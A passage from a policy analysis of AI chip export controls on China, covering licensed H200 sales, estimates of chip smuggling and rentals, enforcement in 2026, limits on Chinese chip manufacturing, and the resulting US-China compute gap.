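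The Trump administration allowed sales of the stronger H200 in December 2025, and its January 2026 rule set the conditions. Under the rule, BIS caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the orders will not take factory capacity from American customers. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, to stop banned companies from renting the chips.

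Sales began slowly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central, a newsletter. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, or roughly the same number of H100-equivalents, had reached mainland China by November. That may be too low, because the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales that Betz reported would amount to around 70,000 chips at about $34,000 each, the average price Megaspeed paid. Either figure is much smaller than the estimates for smuggling. Beijing's own limits on buying American chips probably held sales down more than the American cap did.

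### Orders placed through front companies

TSMC and Samsung make chips to other companies' designs and cannot always tell whose design they are making. A Chinese designer barred from their most advanced production lines can have another company place the order. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Huawei had done this by exploiting TSMC's weak checks on its final customers.

These orders break American rules when the design is a restricted AI processor and nobody has obtained a licence. The factory's own records are the best source on how many chips it made, so researchers have less evidence than they do for smuggled servers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves this route out because its list of cases covers only Nvidia chips. A silicon wafer holds dozens of large processors, so one undetected customer could obtain as many chips as a large smuggling ring.

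In January 2025 BIS shifted the burden of proof to chip factories. Its rule on additional due diligence presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor. The factory can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets certain criteria or if an approved company packages the chip. In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline in those criteria by at least eight months. McGuire says the government had not been fully enforcing the restrictions.

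### How the estimates compare

Researchers have estimated chip smuggling by several methods, and their results differ by a factor of hundreds. One method compares trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

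| Method | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Four US court cases (Dennis) | About $974 million of chips and servers | Smuggling that nobody caught; some sums include attempts |
| Purchase and shipping records (Kondi) | 56 chips and 50 shipments, about $15 million in all | Chips that nobody listed by name |
| Trade statistics (Juniewicz) | A gap of $3.2 billion | Whether the servers held restricted chips |
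| Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed (Grunewald) | About 50,000 of 136,000 chips not found | Where the missing chips were |
| Counting sellers in China, 2024 (CNAS) | About 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000 | Chips that end users import for themselves |
| Model combining cases and sellers, through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | How much smuggling goes undetected, which it has to assume |

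Smuggling could explain the trade gap, because exporters have much more reason than importers to lie about what they are shipping. In October Malaysia seized $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A server that left Malaysia under such a label could still be declared as a server in China. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently, or disagree about whether goods that only passed through a port count as exports. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at Megaspeed's average price, it would represent about 95,000 chips, not counting any that smugglers hid from both customs services or sent through other countries.

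Epoch AI's model is the most complete attempt to estimate the total number of chips smuggled to China, and it combines two estimates. The export-side estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model discounts this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives about 530,000. The China-side estimate counts sellers and their sales, much as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. The model puts more weight on the export-side estimate.

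The estimated total depends more on the assumed detection rate than on any single case. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%, and the same evidence implies a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

The Supermicro case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with about 111,000, make up nine tenths of the alleged total. Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, counted the 50,000 chips that Nvidia had not found. If Nvidia later found them all, the alleged total would fall by about two fifths. The final estimate would fall by less, because the model already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted nothing, and because the seller counts do not depend on Megaspeed.

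The three totals are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate and commented on Epoch AI's. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three totals would be wrong in the same direction.

Grunewald also makes the broadest claim, that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures make this plausible. They put smuggled chips at roughly a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Rented chips would have to add around 400,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled and rented chips together to reach 47% of all the compute Chinese developers use. This check is rough, because it compares chip totals from 2025 with a claim made in November 2026. Megaspeed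 alone imported 136,000 chips, many of them more powerful than an H100, so rentals on that scale are possible, though no public source counts them directly.

If the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right, prosecutors and journalists already know about most of the smuggling. If the high end is right, smuggled chips provided most of the AI compute in China, and the official limits on sales were a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers had.

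### Enforcement in 2026

BIS enforces these rules on a budget that Dennis writes is a fraction of the sums smugglers move. It also relies heavily on the companies it regulates, as the Megaspeed audit shows. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and for months it held up plans to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The Justice Department later took over the investigation.

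Uncertainty about the rules made enforcement harder. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad from one section of the regulations to another. Few people noticed at first that this created a problem. Some companies wondered whether the requirement still applied, and Chinese firms set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere to buy chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

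On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance that chips for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China need a licence, wherever the company is. BIS says it has enforced this continuously since November 2023. Bloomberg reported that some officials privately disagreed, and a company accused of breaking the rule during that year could use their doubts in its defence.

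The November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th, went much further. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, the rule made two main changes affecting the routes described above. Most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI processor.

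A data centre falls under the remote-access requirement if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and data centres that work together count as one. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training a large model but would work for running many separate experiments. MIRI's draft treaty, by comparison, would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

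Data centres that already rented more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks the government's claims about the legality of past rentals are contestable. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. Their owners could set up new companies under other names, and while BIS's ownership rule is suspended, BIS also has to list each subsidiary by name.

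Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said that he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed, and that Nvidia could not be held responsible for the companies its customers sold to. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as "evasive and noncommittal". The hearing did not establish that number, which is the most important one for judging the damage.

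McGuire points out that Megaspeed's supply was harder to stop because other Nvidia customers kept supplying the company after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Because Aivres is in the United States, selling chips to it is not an export and needs no licence.

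### Which routes a coalition could close quickly

Licensed sales are the easiest to stop because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the next application. Washington could also close the loophole for Chinese-owned companies in the United States fairly quickly, though it might need new legislation.

The foundry route should be manageable too. TSMC and Samsung run nearly all the factories outside China that take such orders, and each order is large and lasts for months. One mistake can release a great many processors, so the checks have to be strict, but only two companies have to carry them out.

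Large rentals are nearly as exposed to enforcement. Data centres of that size use a lot of electricity and cannot move, and their owners need a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive. Washington can threaten to cut off that supply, which gives it leverage even over chips it has already allowed to be exported. Chinese companies can respond as chip smugglers do, by renting through a firm that looks Singaporean or Malaysian. The rule depends on the seller's "knowledge" of who will use the chips, so it will work only if operators have to find out who their customers really are.

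The best opportunity to stop smuggling is at the point of sale. Grunewald observes that in most known cases, an obscure company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Nvidia and a few server makers could refuse such orders without waiting for better technology, although chips that report their own location would make later checks cheaper. If smuggling is as concentrated as the known cases suggest, stopping a handful of large buyers would remove most of it. But big schemes attract more attention, so the known cases probably exaggerate how concentrated the trade is.

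Smaller dealers and new transit countries would be much harder to control. Kondi traced shipments through India, which is not among the five countries that the November rule added. The coalition also needs help from states that don't make advanced chips and would lose money by helping. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and in November it said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. By then the investigations and the prospect of new controls had hurt its data-centre industry. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said they had stopped about half of the financing deals for new projects.

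Enforcement measures do not recover the chips already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Most of those chips would probably still be working during a slowdown that began in 2027.

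## How far China can make its own AI chips

If a coalition stopped every leak of chips to China, Chinese developers would still have the chips they already own and whatever Chinese factories could make. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year, and about a third of them need foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

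### Chip design

Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. At 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, it runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. At less precise 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend. Tom's Hardware rates the Ascend higher, placing one version between the H100 and the H200. But it says its figure for the Ascend's advantage over the H20 is impossible to verify, because Nvidia's chips of that generation do not support the 4-bit format natively.

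The 950's specifications are also slower than those of the 910C, which Huawei was already selling. According to Epoch AI, this is because many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, through front companies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon in each chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because SMIC would have produced too many defective ones at the larger size.

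Cambricon, the strongest of China's other AI chip designers, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware noted that the target depended on getting production slots at SMIC and scarce memory. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. An earlier launch won't raise output much unless Huawei can also get more parts.

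### Fabrication at SMIC

SMIC's best mass-production process is in the 7 nm class, a label that once described the size of a chip's features but now mostly indicates the generation of the process. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, about twice as many.

SMIC is stuck there because it has no EUV machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) explains that immersion DUV, the most advanced kind of DUV, can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. To reach 7 nm, the factory splits the finest patterns into several coarser ones and prints each in the gaps left by the last. Every pass needs its own exposure and etching, and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier passes.

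Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has ten very fine layers, each needing either one EUV pass or four DUV passes, and that each pass succeeds 98% of the time. About 82% of chips would survive the ten EUV passes, but only about 45% would survive the 40 DUV passes. The fine layers would also take four times as many exposures with DUV, so the same number of machines would produce fewer wafers. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV in 2018, so the method can work commercially, but each further step down in size needs more passes. American Affairs reports that SMIC has pushed its Dutch machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

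Yield is the share of chips that work, and it falls quickly as chips get bigger. If 20 defects land at random on a wafer of 100 small chips, about 82 chips will still work. If the wafer instead holds 25 chips, each four times the size, only about 11 will work, so the yield drops from 82% to 44%.

AI processors are among the largest chips made, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that gives a 70% yield for a Huawei phone processor gives only 12% for a chip of 800 square millimetres. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's pieces of silicon and about 35% for the 950's. Shrinking the pieces from the 910C's size to the 950's would therefore roughly double the working silicon that Huawei gets from each wafer, which may justify a slower chip.

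SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Chinese reports often quote a far larger number, such as the 1.12 million wafers a month that Tao cites, but that total is measured in eight-inch wafers and includes every older process. It equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for AI chips, so if SemiAnalysis is right, about an eighth of SMIC's capacity can make AI chips.

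Even that eighth looks sufficient for Huawei. At a 35% yield, one wafer provides enough silicon for roughly 25 Ascend 950s, so a million a year would take around 4,000 wafers a month, allowing for some losses in packaging. But SMIC's lines also have to make phone processors and serve Huawei's competitors. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. SMIC expects the supply of AI chips to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). The shortage of production slots probably hurts smaller chip designers more than Huawei.

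Huawei is also building its own factories. The Decoder, drawing on SemiAnalysis's work, reported in 2025 that these could match or pass SMIC's capacity by 2026. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 to depend heavily on SMIC.

### Lithography machines, imported and domestic

SMIC's advanced production lines use imported machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, while American, Dutch and Japanese export rules were tightening. Later restrictions blocked sales of many advanced models, but China kept the machines already delivered. Chinese factories can still buy one ASML model that can make 7 nm chips with repeated passes, though the MATCH Act could end those sales.

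Chinese-made immersion DUV machines are only starting to appear. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, delivered its first five this summer, and chip factories have begun testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company plans to build about 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). At 20 a year, Shanghai Aishengna would need nine years to match China's imports of 2021–24, and some critical components still come from Japan.

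The older Chinese maker, SMEE, also says its new machines are entering volume production, with more than 90% of their key components made in China (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). That claim calls for caution, because SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has hardly sold any since. The AI Futures Project advises paying less attention to announcements than to whether factories use the machines to make real wafers. By that standard, the tests SMIC has been running since September 2025 on an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, are better evidence than anything SMEE has announced.

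Forecasts of Chinese DUV differ partly because they cover different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines to start making 7 nm chips at large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. One of its methods compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm production, and its customer TSMC took 11 to begin such production, so at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036. China could therefore make many DUV machines by 2030 and still rely on ASML's for its AI chips.

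China is further from making its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret state project had completed a prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and contains parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. It can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip. The project aims to make one in 2028, though people close to it told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

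The clearest public sign of progress since then came in October, when a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is still three to five years from mass production. A weak source exposes wafers slowly, and ASML's sources had reached about 250 watts by the time chipmakers adopted EUV for mass production. Even with a working source, China would not have a complete machine, because the optics, light-sensitive coatings and moving stages all have to work together for months on end.

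UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. The AI Futures Project's comparison with ASML points to large-scale production in the late 2030s, and its other method points to a later date. The comparison rests on one case, because only ASML has ever produced EUV tools at scale. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, and they have hired former ASML staff. Sources close to the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those hires. AI could also speed up the work by writing control software and simulating experiments, though the forecasters are very uncertain how much. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and Chinese firms provide less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines need.

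### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip output today. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because one bad layer or connection can spoil a whole stack. CXMT, China's largest memory chipmaker, has a yield of only 20% to 30% on HBM3E, a recent generation, compared with about 70% for SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation. The company still planned to begin limited production by the end of December, because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere.

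Chinese firms have so far covered the shortage with a stockpile. They bought roughly 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for between one and two million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price, and in September Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%.

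Huawei has partly worked around the problem. Half of this year's Ascends are the 950PR version, which probably uses a cheaper memory similar to that in phones. This memory has the same capacity as the 910C's but supplies data half as fast. The lower speed matters little when a model processes a long prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It matters much more when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

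Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will provide enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, the better version of the 950. That estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total output would be about 14% lower.

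### Other tools, packaging and software

China has done much better in etching and deposition than in lithography. James reports that NAURA and other Chinese companies now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition tools, but this is fairly weak evidence of progress because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. The memory maker YMTC is a better sign. It got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

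China is strong in chip packaging because foreign companies have sent assembly work there for decades. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding one chip on top of another. Huawei hopes to use these tools to stack layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into a chip without finer lithography. It has begun with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan to stack its Ascend AI chips before 2030.

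The chips that Huawei does make are less useful because of their software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although its specifications suggest about 80%.

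Running finished models is easier than training them. Tao reports that an open-source project supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems, and one Chinese analyst thinks Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many such tasks. Huawei says it wants its chips to run every AI model (The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). Export controls may help, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips report problems that Huawei can then fix.

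### Linking weaker chips together

According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei admits that one of its Ascend chips cannot match one Nvidia chip, but says its linked systems are the most powerful in the world. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips with optical cables, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due this quarter, will join 8,192.

The chip counts exaggerate Huawei's advantage. Any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared connections that may be congested. The system's performance depends on whether software can keep the busiest exchanges between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published measurements that would show this. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix also uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable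 Nvidia system, though Chinese operators may accept that if electricity is easier to get than chips.

Linking chips into one large system can let a developer train a model that would be impractical to train on scattered chips, but it doesn't increase the total supply. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs. A coalition should look at the linked systems to judge whether China could complete one very large training run, and at the total supply to judge how many experiments and AI researchers all Chinese developers could run at once.

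### Total output in 2026

Two sets of estimates compare Huawei's total output with Nvidia's. In December 2025, McGuire based his on an assumed number of chips for the coming year. Epoch AI later added up the memory available from each source and calculated how many chips it could support. The comparison below converts both sets using the same weights.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
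|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 650,000 | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | about 1.3 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 | under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. McGuire assumed 6.75 million chips.

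The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. McGuire's aggressive estimate for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, four times the US government's figure, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. So analysts have underestimated Huawei before, partly because they didn't know how much foreign silicon and memory it had collected. Still, doubling Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would raise Huawei's share to only about 8%.

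These figures leave out Chinese designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power made in China, which would put the national total at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison with Nvidia also leaves out Google, AMD and other American designers, so it understates the coalition's advantage.

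H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which understates how well Ascend chips perform for some uses. Nvidia's advantage over the chips that use Chinese HBM is nearly 200 to 1 in arithmetic but about 71 to 1 in memory bandwidth, and bandwidth often matters more when a model is generating answers. Neither measure accounts for the software problems.

Epoch AI also splits the gap in computing power into two causes. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation for each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, as CXMT adds capacity and improves its yield, and the computation ratio to rise to nine. Weaker chips would then limit China about as much as the shortage of memory does. Huawei could put more processors beside each stack of memory, but it would need more wafers from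 SMIC, and manufacturing capacity might become its next bottleneck. A coalition that relied only on memory controls would lose much of its leverage around then. Restrictions on lithography machines and their servicing would matter more, because they limit both how dense SMIC's chips are and how many wafers it can make.

### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls created the industry they were supposed to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese factories could buy most foreign machines, though not EUV ones, and had little reason to risk their wafers on local ones. The controls gave Chinese suppliers guaranteed customers and gave Beijing a reason to fund those suppliers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes SMIC's captive AI market to American sanctions and reports that SMIC is using 93.7% of its capacity and raising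 prices. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance.

Defenders of the export controls answer that China was already pursuing self-reliance before them. The state assigned SMEE to build a domestic lithography machine in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a goal in 2015. The national chip fund began its first two phases before the October 2022 controls and is now spending $48 billion in its third. CNAS acknowledges that the controls "intensified these efforts" but points out that China still cannot produce advanced chips at scale.

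These positions are compatible, since controls can increase the effort that goes into an industry while reducing its output. Separating the two effects would require knowing what China would have built without the controls. No one can observe that, but some comparisons approximate it.

After two decades of state support, SMEE had sold hardly any of its more advanced machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Two years later, with ASML's best DUV machines blocked, SMIC was testing a domestic one. This supports the critics, because state support had been in place all along, while customers had become more willing to buy. But engineers had also gained experience in those years, and some had come from ASML.

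The United States did not restrict machines that bond chips together, and Chinese firms can still import them from the Dutch market leader, Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of that year. Chinese firms thus bought more of the best foreign tool where they still could, while turning to local suppliers in restricted fields. However, fear of future controls may have inflated the Besi orders, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA has launched a competing machine even though Besi's are still available.

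Comparing YMTC with CXMT would be more convincing. Both companies make memory chips and were founded in 2016, but the United States restricted YMTC in 2022 and has treated CXMT more leniently. If the controls were the main cause of the switch to Chinese tools, as critics argue, YMTC should have switched much faster than CXMT. YMTC's figures fit the critics' account, but they are weak evidence without the same figures for CXMT.

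The evidence that controls reduced output is more direct. When Huawei lost access to TSMC, its next chip was slower than its last. When foreign memory ran short, Huawei used slower memory in half the chips it made, and its customers paid more. SMIC is still at 7 nm, eight years after TSMC began producing chips at that node.

Loosening the controls might not reverse China's push for self-reliance. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held purchases down. Chinese observers cited in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. State media have an interest in that message, but Beijing's limits on purchases are consistent with it. If the observers are right, the controls may already have had most of their effect on China's determination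 to make its own chips, and lifting them would mainly give Chinese developers more computing power.

If the coalition wants to slow AI development for only a few years, the chip output China loses to export controls matters more than the extra effort it puts into making its own tools, because a new tool industry takes much longer to produce results. The critics' argument that controls spur this effort would be stronger if the coalition had to restrain China into the late 2030s, since by then Chinese factories might no longer need anything the coalition could withhold.

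## How long the advantage lasts

Nvidia will make more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei this year. The gap between American and Chinese developers is smaller, because Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, and most of the chips they bought in earlier years still work. Dan Wang estimates in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November) that the United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack (2026) estimates about nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought.

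How long the coalition's compute advantage lasts depends on how fast each side adds chips. Whether the advantage can support a ban on dangerous AI also depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, and that amount keeps falling for any fixed level of capability.

### Adding up the compute gap

The compute gap is the American installed base divided by all the compute that Chinese developers can use, wherever the chips are. The Chinese total consists of domestic, licensed, smuggled and rented chips. Each part changes from year to year in the same way:

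next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions

No public source counts all four parts for the same date, but separate estimates give a rough total for the end of 2026.

| Compute available to Chinese developers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025, from all sources | about 2 million |
| Made in China in 2026 | about 1.1 million |
| H200s imported under licence in 2026 | 40,000–70,000 |
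| Smuggled in 2026 | up to about 700,000 |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Total | about 4–5 million |

The first row follows from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the compute in China at the time. The rental figure comes from *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews that cites the South China Morning Post.

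Smuggling in 2026 is the least certain part of the total. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in this year's public statistics. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, about what the chips missing from Megaspeed cost, that would buy about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but part of the trade was probably in ordinary servers. They also say that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, which roughly fits the 660,000 to 1.4 million smuggled chips implied by the table. The total is still likely to be a little high, because it doesn't subtract retired chips and treats every chip as installed on the day it leaves the factory.

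Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If American data centres received the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain about 17 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia alone that year, roughly four times the Chinese total. Adding chips from earlier years, and from Google, Amazon and AMD, would bring the ratio closer to Wang's figure of seven or Parrack's of nine.

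### Why cutting supply works slowly

An export ban stops a country from adding foreign chips but doesn't remove the ones it already has. Suppose the United States starts the year with 30 million H100-equivalents and China with five million, one million of them rented abroad, so the United States has six times as many. During the year, a tenth of all chips go out of use, American companies add 30 million, and Chinese factories add one million. Smuggling, licensed sales and new rentals would add another two million to the Chinese total if nobody stopped them. These numbers are illustrative, but they resemble the estimates above.

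| What the coalition does | US stock after a year | Chinese stock after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 57 million | 7.5 million | 7.6x |
| Stops new chips and new rentals | 57 million | 5.5 million | 10.4x |
| Also ends existing rentals | 57 million | 4.6 million | 12.4x |
| Does all this, and stops adding chips itself | 27 million | 4.6 million | 5.9x |

Even with perfect enforcement, Chinese developers finish the year with only 8% less compute than they started with. The gap doubles mainly because the United States nearly doubles its own stock. If the coalition froze its own chip purchases as part of its restraint, the gap would stay at about 6x. But Parrack has in mind a limit on the compute that companies use for research. They would keep deploying AI, so they could keep building data centres and the gap could keep widening.

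MIRI expects the stock of chips held by states outside its proposed agreement to shrink, because chips wear out and become obsolete. It does not estimate how fast. If no chips are added, a stock that loses 10% a year takes more than six years to halve, and one that loses 20% a year takes about three.

Chips also become obsolete more slowly when their owner cannot replace them. An American company may scrap a working chip because a newer one would make better use of the same electricity and floor space. A Chinese company that cannot buy anything newer will keep the old chip running, and China has the electricity for it. Chhabra (2025) said in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, that China keeps 80% to 100% more generating capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15% more.

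Rented chips are the exception, since a Chinese developer loses them as soon as the data centre's owner cuts off access. The developer keeps any model it has already trained on them.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

On 2 December Rhodium Group published estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China up to 2030 under two American policies. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the total compute available to Chinese firms, so it counts American chips by location and Chinese compute by who can use it. Read literally, this definition would count a chip in Texas twice if a Chinese company rents it, and would leave out an American company's chips in Europe.

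In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach to China. Chinese companies can keep renting American compute, but from large American cloud companies instead of obscure firms in Southeast Asia. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce controls on remote access and smuggling, and revoke the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium then varies how well China expands its own chip production.

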